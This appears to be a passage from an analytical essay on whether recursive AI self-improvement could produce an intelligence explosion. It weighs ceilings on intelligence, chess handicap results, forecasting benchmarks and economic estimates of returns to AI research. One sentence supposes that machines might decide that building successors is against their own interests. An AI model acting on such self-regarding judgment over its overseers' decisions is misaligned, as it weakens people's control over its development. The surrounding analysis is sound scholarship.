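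Human history supports Chalmers's argument. As a commenter on *Brain Efficiency* put it, people may be "the dumbest species possible" that can still build up technology. A species would start a civilisation as soon as it became intelligent enough, so the first to do so would probably be only just above the threshold. Cannell agrees that being first is weak evidence about the limits of biology.

The argument is weaker for features that evolution has been improving for much longer. Neurons first evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, and animals that waste less energy need less food, so it would not be much of a coincidence if neurons were close to the best that living cells can do. Laughlin (2014) argues in *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?* that neurons have to use energy efficiently and that this shapes how brains are organised. Cannell also notes that primates,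 whales and elephants evolved large brains independently, which may mean that they ran into similar biological limits. These limits need not apply to machines, which do not have to be made of cells, find food or fit through a birth canal.

People could also be at what Chalmers calls a local maximum, where no easy path leads from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. Reaching a better design would mean first passing through worse ones, which evolution can rarely do because each generation has to survive. Engineers can abandon a design and start again, so a local maximum for evolution need not be a ceiling for machines.

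Chalmers's argument is strongest against a ceiling exactly at the human level. It is much weaker against a ceiling at five or ten times that level, because such a ceiling would require no coincidence. Suppose someone with no other evidence thinks the ceiling is equally likely to fall in each of the six factors of ten between the human level and a million times that level. They would then see a one-in-three chance that it falls below a hundred times the human level.

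The argument also does not apply to a ceiling set by training data. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so progress could slow near the human level for reasons unrelated to evolution. Training data is less of a limit when AI can produce its own. Cannell estimates that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, matched human champions after about 40,000 games. It went on to surpass them.

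## Limits set by problems and by the nature of thinking

AlphaZero surpassed the best human Go players, but no program can keep getting better at Go forever. The game has an optimal strategy, and a machine that followed it could not play any better, however good its chips or training data. Other tasks have similar ceilings. Some thinkers also believe that thinking itself has a ceiling, and that people have already reached it.

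### Tic-tac-toe and chess

Hutter imagines a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. The most intelligent thing anyone can do there is play perfectly, and a simple program can learn to do that by playing against itself. Faster computers would finish more games per second but would not play them any better, so such a world could have an explosion in speed but not in intelligence.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, called minimax. The player follows every possible line of play to the end of the game, then works backwards to find the moves that guarantee the best result. This would take far too much computation, so chess programs can keep getting closer to the ceiling without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

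Minds at such a ceiling could differ only in their speed and the information they have. If people were close to it, which Hutter doubts, they could record what a society of much faster machines was doing, replay it in slow motion and understand it.

### Giving away a rook

Chess programs almost always beat people in ordinary games, so the results are a poor measure of how much better the programs are. Games with a handicap are more informative, and volunteers have adapted the free program Leela Chess Zero to start games without some of its pieces.

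Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games that the chess program Leela played without one of its rooks in November 2025. Its opponents, strong club players and masters with an average rating of 2,166, had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at the speed of a fast "blitz" game. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. In each loss, its opponent's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by another chess program. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap programs on home computers, estimates that at this pace an opponent would need a rating of about 2,400 to match Leela without a rook, and about 2,600 to match it without a knight.

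People do much worse when they have less time. Playing without a rook, Leela won 39 blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost nine. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In a 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that of all the grandmasters and masters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

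The chess program Leela, playing people at rook odds (starting without one of its rooks), did about 600 Elo points better in blitz than in slow chess, which means its odds of winning were about 32 times higher. Much of its lead over people therefore comes from thinking faster.

Perfect play is also a different skill from beating people. A minimax player that had lost a rook would calculate that every move loses against a perfect opponent, so it would have no basis for choosing among them. Leela wins such games by keeping the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. This would not work in tic-tac-toe, because any careful person can force a draw. People have reached the ceiling in tic-tac-toe but are at least a rook below it in chess.

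### A proved limit on matrix multiplication

Nobody knows how far today's chess programs are from perfect play, but mathematicians now know exactly one of the limits on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication matters to AI because neural networks spend most of their computation on it.

The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 later researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries and a computer has to produce them all. Many researchers expected the true limit to be 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described this as the goal mathematicians were approaching.

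In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The proof came from a collection of mathematics that OpenAI's AI had generated, and Maier (2026) explains it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. An October paper from the same collection had already shown that 9/4 is achievable. Pass (2026) then proved this independently in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and Shpilka (2026) also gave an explicit method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

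The November proof shows that nobody can do better, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, using it repeatedly would shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would end up smaller than the minimum size set by another theorem, so no such method can exist. OpenAI has also proved the value of the exponent in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

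The best human method was already fairly close to this ceiling. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, the ordinary method takes 1,000 times as many operations as a method with exponent 9/4, and the best method of 2024 takes about three times as many. So at that size, even an infinitely intelligent designer could have improved the 2024 method only about threefold by lowering the exponent.

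The theorem limits only one step of AI's work, matrix multiplication, and only in the number of arithmetic operations it requires. It does not limit how fast a chip can perform each operation or prevent anyone from designing an AI that needs fewer matrix multiplications. Maier expects no effect on practical computing, because the theorem describes how the number of operations grows for extremely large matrices.

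### Missing information and chaos

Some questions can't be answered because the necessary information is missing. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, points out that most of the past has left no trace, and no amount of reasoning can recover it. Any number of observations may also not be enough to determine what causes what. An AI with all the data people have ever collected would still have to run experiments to learn some causes.

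In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If the errors doubled every day, measuring a hundred times as precisely would extend a reliable forecast by less than a week, and measuring a million times as precisely would extend it by about 20 days. Quantum physics eventually prevents any further gain in precision.

Extra speed can help just as little in searching through combinations. If every extra item on a list doubles the number of combinations to check, a computer a hundred times as fast can handle only six more items in the same time. A more intelligent machine may find a shortcut, but some problems have none.

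A hundredfold gain in one ability can therefore bring only a small gain in another. But Raye thinks better use of the computers and information already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge, and he does not conclude that machines will be only slightly better than people.

### Are people already near the limit in forecasting?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that people are already close to the limit at many tasks. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that people lack computing power in chess and knowledge in medical research, while writing has intrinsic limits. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess. The pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI itself, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

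Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that depends on chance.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, shows how irreducible error creates a ceiling. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the best anyone can tell from the available information is that an event has a 90% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 90% and scores 0.09 on average, and more intelligence could not improve on that without new information. Someone who says 80% averages 0.10,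 which is only slightly worse.

Nobody knows the best possible score for forecasts of real events, but several works, including *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning*, accept that there is a ceiling.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast world events, adds that the height of this ceiling is still unknown.

The natural comparison is with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting such events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. Cassi AI's system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The institute considers the results better evidence that AI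 matches superforecasters than that it outperforms them.

It is disputed whether AI has even matched the superforecasters. They last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares a human score fixed two years ago with AI systems that keep improving. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059.

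Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the test had clearly beaten that estimate. The market may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or the test may have too few questions to reveal a small advantage.

Live forecasting contests between people and AI systems are also close. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on Metaculus's leaderboard. Astral Codex Ten considers the best people and the best AI systems too close to rank.

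Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows AI to match people, so the test is whether AI then levels off or moves far ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says this should become clear within a year or two. *AI is not normal technology* says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be, but the 2026 results do not yet support that for forecasting.

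Even if forecasts reached a ceiling on accuracy, they could still become much cheaper and faster. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The number of good forecasts could therefore explode even if the best ones hardly improved.

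### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Minds, like tasks, can have ceilings. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this hypothetical ability universality. It requires more than being able to build a machine as intelligent as oneself, because each machine in an endless series could build an equal without any rise in intelligence.

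Sceptics called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". For decades, AI researchers had built programs that learned for a while and then stopped making progress. The best known were AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Programs that learned from experience could not go beyond a predefined subject, and more general programs "learned" only when people programmed them.

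Animals seem to support the sceptics. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. People may have a higher ceiling of the same kind. There is also a theoretical reason to expect such a ceiling. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lets it generalise from limited evidence. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but restrict what the learner can discover, so any learner fast enough to be useful may be limited in scope.

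Hall offers evolution as a counterexample to the sceptics' reasoning. Like AM, evolution searches for improvements and builds on what it finds, so by that reasoning it should have stopped improving at single-celled life. He also argues that a small difference in ability can't explain how much people differ from their closest relatives. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years. Hall infers that modern humans crossed a threshold and acquired a general ability to learn.

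Mathematics also offers some support. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI is based on, can find any regularity in a sequence of data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations.

Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die, but science as a whole carries on, with no limit in sight on what it can learn. The community also addresses the problem of inductive bias, because scientists with different assumptions can explore different possibilities until one of them succeeds. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a scientist, they can build a community of such machines.

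This is good evidence that a community can learn far more than any of its members, but weaker evidence of universality. Science has accumulated knowledge without improving scientists' brains, whereas universality is about a mind improving itself. Four centuries of progress are also compatible with a ceiling that science has not yet reached.

The sceptics' argument from experience has weakened since 2007. Hall thought early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. Programs that help build better programs no longer look like a dead end, but this does not establish that AI could improve itself without limit, because people still direct the work.

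Hall suspected that the average person falls just short of universality and that research scientists may reach it. Unlimited self-improvement would then require a community of machines at the level of research scientists, so he expected a slower takeoff than some other writers did. He also thought that running one human-level AI would take one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers. Computing power is now a much smaller obstacle to assembling such a community, since Anthropic alone runs tens of thousands of AI agents at once.

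### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hall. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that all people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. In his view, machines could exceed people only in speed and memory.

A computer that can do a few basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A supercomputer is faster than a laptop, but both can compute the same things. By analogy, Deutsch believes that the ability to create explanations is also universal. He argues that if some facts about the world were forever beyond human understanding, they might as well be supernatural from the human point of view.

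A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who worked through a chess program's calculations by hand would play as well as the program, but might have no idea why its moves were good. Time also limits what people can understand. At one position per second, a person would need almost 12 days without a break to examine a million positions. A person could in principle follow an explanation that takes a thousand years, but no one lives long enough to do it.

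Even if Deutsch is right, machines could become vastly more productive than people. Hall calculates what a human-level AI could do if it ran a thousand times as fast as a person:

- read an average book in one second
- complete a college course in ten minutes
- research and write a book in two or three hours
- produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks

Even on Cannell's estimates, energy would not rule out machines that think a thousand times as fast as humans. Machines could go from human speed to that speed within a few years and then get no faster. Deutsch's view is therefore compatible with a weak explosion if speed counts as intelligence, as it does for Loosemore and Goertzel but not for Chalmers.

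Hall similarly expects machines to differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively". He finds this heartening because people could eventually learn whatever the machines discovered. It is less reassuring for anyone who has to keep up with the machines, since a person who spent an entire career studying such a machine's first few weeks of output would be decades behind by the end.

### What AI's proofs show about human limits

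Mathematics is a good place to test whether people are close to the upper limit of intelligence, because mathematicians don't need experiments and chance plays no part in whether a theorem is true. If they fail to find a proof that exists, it isn't for lack of information.

Specialists had worked on the exponent of matrix multiplication for more than fifty years. Within about two months, OpenAI's AI-generated papers lowered it to 9/4 and then proved that it could go no lower. Maier reports that the same collection includes results on two other problems, Kakeya and local smoothing. These results make it hard to believe that human mathematicians were already finding nearly everything a better mind could.

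AI's successes in mathematics do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to far surpass people at some tasks, as it has in chess. These successes are weak evidence about how well AI could forecast elections, because even a perfect reasoner would lack some of the information it needed.

They also do not refute Deutsch. Within four weeks of OpenAI's paper on the faster method, both Pass and Shpilka had published their own explanations of how to reach 9/4. People had not found the method first, but they could understand it once they saw it. The proof that 9/4 is the minimum is a harder test, because it is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers. Lean can establish that the theorem is true without anyone understanding why. If specialists could never understand the proof, even with plenty of time and help, that would count against Deutsch.

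The proofs also give little indication of how much higher machines could go. The ratio of fifty-seven years of human work to two months is about 340, but it doesn't measure how much better the AI is at mathematics, because the AI started from ideas that people developed over those decades, including Strassen's theory. A fair comparison would also have to count the work and the failed attempts on both sides. The ceiling in mathematics is higher than the level people had reached on their own, but it could be three times as high or ten thousand times as high.

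## Whether improvement would stall far below the ceiling

Even if the ceiling is very high, machines may never get near it. The ceiling could be a hundred times human intelligence, but self-improvement could stall at two or ten times because each generation of machines was only slightly better than the last.

### The capped argument

Chalmers thought it reasonable to doubt that machines could go on designing better machines for ever, so he suggested limiting his argument to a certain number of generations, k. The limited version has four premises:

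1. People build an AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
2. For at least k generations, each machine can design a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed percentage.
3. Together, k gains of that size multiply intelligence by at least a hundred.
4. Nothing prevents people or machines from using these abilities.

If all four are true, machines reach a hundred times the human level. This capped argument works for any ceiling at or above that level.

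With a gain of 10% per generation, k has to be at least 49. Chalmers's example was k = 100, for which a gain of 4.7% per generation is enough. The argument doesn't limit how long this takes, and if each generation took two years, 49 of them would take almost a century, which is too slow for a weak explosion.

Chalmers thought the most serious obstacle was a decision not to continue. People might ban the research, or machines might conclude that building successors was against their interests. Whether machines could keep improving if nobody stopped them depends on the premise about successors, which is the proportionality thesis applied to k generations. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

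The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest to arguing that improvement would stall, objecting that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument requires every gain to be at least a certain size, so a series of shrinking gains does not meet its conditions. His answer is correct, but it leaves open whether machines can keep making gains of that size.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences pointed out that the same reasoning seems to apply to teaching. If people could train a teacher better than any existing one, that teacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that the proportionality thesis holds for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may eventually limit the gains. A designer of machines has more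 freedom because it can change the learner itself as well as how the learner is taught.

### How quickly the gains can shrink

The gains do not have to stay the same size, but if they start small, they cannot shrink by much. In Chalmers's example of gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21%. The table gives original calculations for gains that start at 10% and shrink more slowly. Machines start at the human level, set at 1. "Shrinkage" is the percentage by which the logarithm of the gain falls in each generation. For small gains, this is almost the same as the percentage by which the gain itself falls.

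| Shrinkage per generation | Level that intelligence approaches | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 49 |
| 1% | 13,800 | 66 |
| 2% | 117 | 168 |
| 3% | 24 | Never reaches it |
| 5% | 6.7 | Never reaches it |
| 10% | 2.6 | Never reaches it |
| 50% | 1.2 | Never reaches it |

If each gain is 2% smaller than the last, the endless series adds up to 50 full-size gains, because 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 50. Fifty gains of 10% multiply intelligence by 117. If each gain is 3% smaller, the series adds up to only 33 full-size gains, which is too few. The most shrinkage that still leaves enough gains is about 2.1%.

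How strict this condition is depends on the size of the first gain. If the first generation doubles intelligence, a hundredfold rise takes the equivalent of about seven doublings, and the gains can shrink by up to 15% per generation. If the first gain is tenfold, they can shrink by almost half each time. The capped argument is therefore fragile if AI improves through many small steps, and much less so if it improves through a few large ones.

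Improvement can also stall even if there is no ceiling. If the logarithms of the gains shrink in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, intelligence eventually passes every finite level. But if the first gain is 10%, it would take more than 10²⁰ generations to reach a hundred times the human level.

### Yudkowsky's argument against a stop in between

Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement should either halt quickly or accelerate enormously, which would make a stall at, say, 20 times the human level unlikely. On this view, self-improvement resembles a nuclear chain reaction. It takes off if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and dies out if each leads to fewer.

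The arithmetic partly supports this. The final level is very sensitive to how fast the gains shrink. Raising the shrinkage from 1% to 5% lowers it from 13,800 times the human level to 6.7 times. If the first gain is 10%, someone who has no idea how fast the gains will shrink, and so considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, should expect an 86% chance of stopping below twice the human level, a 12% chance of stopping between twice and a hundred times, and a 2% chance of going further. A stop in between is unlikely, as Yudkowsky says, but mainly because an early stop is so likely.

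If the first gain is a doubling, the same reasoning gives an 85% chance of stopping between twice and a hundred times the human level. These figures leave out gains that grow from one generation to the next, which Yudkowsky has in mind when he predicts enormous acceleration. They also assume that the gains shrink at a constant rate, whereas real progress might slow until someone found a new method and then speed up again.

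Yudkowsky has some evidence that the gains need not shrink. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he refers to his earlier work on the evolution of the human brain, which grew over the last few million years even though large brains have drawbacks. He infers that extra brain size was bringing increasing returns, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. This suggests that returns to intelligence had not collapsed by the time evolution reached humans, but it gives little evidence about returns at ten or fifty times the human level.

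### Turing as evidence

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing's design ability was not vastly greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. Similarly, a 10% gain in intelligence might lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%.

Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that the example relies on equating intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

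Chalmers can answer the second objection by restating the argument in terms of design ability alone, as he does elsewhere. Thorstad replies that Turing's achievements might then show that Turing's design ability was far above average, in which case a large difference in ability led to a large difference in results. Thorstad is right that one example cannot support a claim about 49 generations.

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he is mainly criticizing the claim that growth keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude. The capped argument requires growth of only two orders of magnitude, and that growth need not accelerate. This is a less extraordinary claim, though it still needs good evidence.

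### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's most general reason for expecting a stall is that research problems get harder as the easier ones are solved, just as the fish left in a pond are harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 new drug approvals in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining problems would be just as hard.

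Better AI can supply more research, however, which a new drug cannot. Progress then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how it could. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years from 1971 to 2014, although research productivity fell 18-fold. That is about 21 doublings, so each took only about 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the research computers could do, as in Solomonoff's model, the supply would easily have outpaced the difficulty, though factories and money might still have run short.

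Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) puts the fishing argument into an equation. The speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by "recalcitrance", Bostrom's term for how strongly a system resists improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth approaches a constant speed. Benthall concludes that there would then be no intelligence explosion.

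But improvement at a constant speed can be fast. If machines gained one human level of intelligence every month, they would reach a hundred times the human level in a little over eight years, though at one level every decade it would take almost a thousand years. Benthall's equation does not determine the speed, so it rules out exponential growth but not a weak explosion.

### Large inputs, small results

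Thorstad also objects that even enormous gains in computing power bring only modest gains in ability. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

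Ord points out that in chess and Go, a steady rise in Elo ratings is an exponential rise in playing strength. Thorstad's evidence from games therefore shows only that the growth looks linear on one of two reasonable scales.

Ord's point is less effective against the other three examples. Chaos limits weather forecasts, and a forecaster who needs a hundred times the computing power for each extra day gains only one day from that increase, whatever scale is used to measure the improvement. Thorstad's evidence is therefore a good reason to expect some abilities to rise much less than a hundredfold, but a weaker reason to expect AI research itself to stall, because AI can improve algorithms as well as use more computing power.

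### Bottlenecks inside AI research

Progress can also stall because one part of the process does not speed up, as in Amdahl's law. Thorstad considers it implausible that every important bottleneck would be overcome.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bottleneck could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose that training an AI requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. Some processes also have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

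Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results a computer can easily check, such as making a finished model run faster. Designing a new type of model is harder to check. A burst of progress in the first kind of work could look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then fade.

Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that bottlenecks always limit this kind of feedback. He wrote that the world is full of systems that improve themselves, such as robots that make better robots and empires that use their armies to gain more territory. In practice, he argued, these systems grow linearly or level off. Science has far more researchers than it had a century ago, but Chollet thinks it advances no faster.

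In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people found ways around one shortage after another. This example refutes the claim that no complex system can grow exponentially. But it gives little reason to expect an explosion, because at 3% a year the economy would take more than 150 years to grow a hundredfold.

Yudkowsky has a better reply to Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Suppose AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but could not do new experiments in physics or biology. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would have to make do with smaller, quicker experiments. If so, bottlenecks would remove 95% of the speed-up, but the researchers would still do a century of research in two years.

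### The need for data and experience

Bottlenecks can also lie outside the machine. Benthall analyses prediction, which he considers part of every kind of intelligence, and identifies four ways to get better at it:

- **Accuracy:** a machine can calculate more exactly what its evidence implies, but it cannot do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed:** it can find faster methods, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
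- **Starting assumptions:** it cannot improve what it believes before seeing any evidence, because it would need evidence to know which beliefs were better.
- **Data:** it can collect more, but it has to interact with the world to do so.

Benthall infers that a machine would soon stop improving if it only rewrote its own code. He accepts that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

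The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but Benthall does not estimate how far away they are. Yudkowsky calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova is not infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. Starting assumptions also restrict a machine less than they might seem to, because it can use existing data to test many designs for its successor and build the one whose assumptions fit the world best.

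Chollet similarly argues that intelligence develops only in a suitable body, culture and environment. He cites children who grow up in the wild and do not acquire language, and people with exceptionally high IQs whose achievements are not correspondingly exceptional. He concludes that improving a machine's "brain" alone would do little to raise its intelligence, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does little to raise a factory's output.

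Yudkowsky answers that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch in three days of playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He also thinks differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Similarly, the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee could not build a rocket did not show that people could never reach the Moon.

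Go is an unusually favourable example because a computer can simulate the whole game perfectly, which it can't do for a new drug's effects on patients. AI research lies between the two. Its experiments run on computers, so machines can do them without waiting for factories or clinical trials, but each one uses computing power.

### Measured returns to AI research

Economists have tried to measure whether AI research gets harder faster than better AI can make up for it. The usual measure, the returns to software research, is the ratio λ/β from the growth equations. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total amount of research doubles. Fully automated research can keep accelerating without more chips only if this number is above 1.

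Tadepalli estimates the ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. His main evidence on efficiency is the fall in the computing power that AI needs to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Researchers inferred this fall from the prices of models with downloadable weights, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training and concludes that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. He measures research effort by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, giving a ratio of 1.07.

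Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill, and Davidson and Houlden. The table's last column, calculated for this report, shows how long a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take at each central estimate. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, that researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), and that the gain would take one year if progress kept its initial pace.

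| Estimate | Field | Ratio | Range | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 20 months |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 10 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 8 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 8 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 5 months |

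Eth and Davidson give no central estimate, only a range from 1 to 4.

The central estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1, but a hundredfold rise in efficiency does not require a ratio above 1. A ratio of 0.83 rules out lasting acceleration but still allows that rise in less than two years. A stall would require a much lower ratio. At 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the rise would take about 49 years, or between five and six years if λ is 1/2. All these times would be about four times as long if software began by improving threefold a year.

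The greatest uncertainty is about how fast AI software is improving. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress show lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for all improvements together. With Tadepalli's figure for research effort, these would give ratios of about 0.5 and 2.7. The estimates measure different things, so the true range may be narrower.

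These ratios describe research that AI does almost entirely by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents.

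The feedback is therefore about three-fifths as strong as it would need to be, although Cunningham and colleagues find that it has been getting stronger. Their estimate is rough, and it doesn't mean progress is about to stall, because laboratories are still adding researchers and chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible, and together these results fit that conclusion.

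### Are there enough chips for experiments?

The measured returns may be misleading if AI researchers run out of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, the researchers would have to share the same machines.

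How serious this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments start out equally important, and then labour rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. The standard economic formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
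| 0 (labour cannot replace experiments at all) | None |
| 1/2 | About twofold |
| 1 | Tenfold |
| 2 | About 30-fold |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their estimates ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what they need for experiments. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, lasting acceleration is less likely than his simulations suggest.

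One reason to doubt that experiments would block progress is that better software lets them need less computation. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can train twice as many. Faster researchers could also plan their experiments more carefully. Yudkowsky guesses that making computers a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold, so he sees researchers' thinking as the scarcer resource. But he wrote this in 2017, when experiments were much smaller.

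However, Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on increasing computing power. They cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that software improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If some improvements work only at large scale, small experiments may miss them, and experiments that use less compute will help less than they seem to.

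A shortage of chips might also be temporary, because companies can spend the money they earn from better AI on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues adopt a general method that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed for analysing such connected feedback loops. The method uses a matrix, or table of numbers, that records how strongly each input, such as software or chips, speeds up the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

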